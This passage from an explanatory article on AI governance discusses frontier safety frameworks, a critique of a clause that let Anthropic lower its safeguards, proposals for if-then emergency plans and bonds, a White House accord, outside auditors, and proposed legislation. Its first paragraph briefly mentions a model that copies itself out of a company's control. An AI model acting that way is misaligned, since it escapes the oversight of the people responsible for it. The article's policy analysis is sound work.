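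Each framework mainly controls one company's decisions and treats each type of hazard separately. None has a clear response to a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself further. Mengesha also criticises a clause that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could release all the others from their promises.

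Anthropic has newly offered to follow stricter rules if others do. This offer works in the opposite direction, but it requires confidence that competitors are complying. Mengesha proposes that a public authority publish a set of emergency scenarios and collect if-then plans for each one from companies, cloud providers and government agencies. The authority could compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would add a penalty that the company cannot waive, which is what voluntary frameworks most obviously lack.

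### Outside auditors and the White House accord

Independent checks are the main answer to the complaint that companies judge themselves. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's use of evaluators who work inside the company.

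Outside auditors of this kind could have caught some of the problems described above, such as the gap in Anthropic's filters. If every leading company let them in, it would also be harder for any one company to argue that its competitors are doing less. But auditors cannot make an ambiguous test conclusive, as METR found after months inside Anthropic, and a company can still withdraw from a voluntary accord.

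Amodei therefore wants legislation as well. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. The government could use a defined procedure to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects its decisions to be contested, because nobody can yet assess the risks reliably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that such a law should let states pass stricter laws and should not protect companies from lawsuits.

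A law would also change who can move a threshold. An auditor at Anthropic in February 2026 could have reported that the company was about to drop its promise to pause, but could not have prevented the change.
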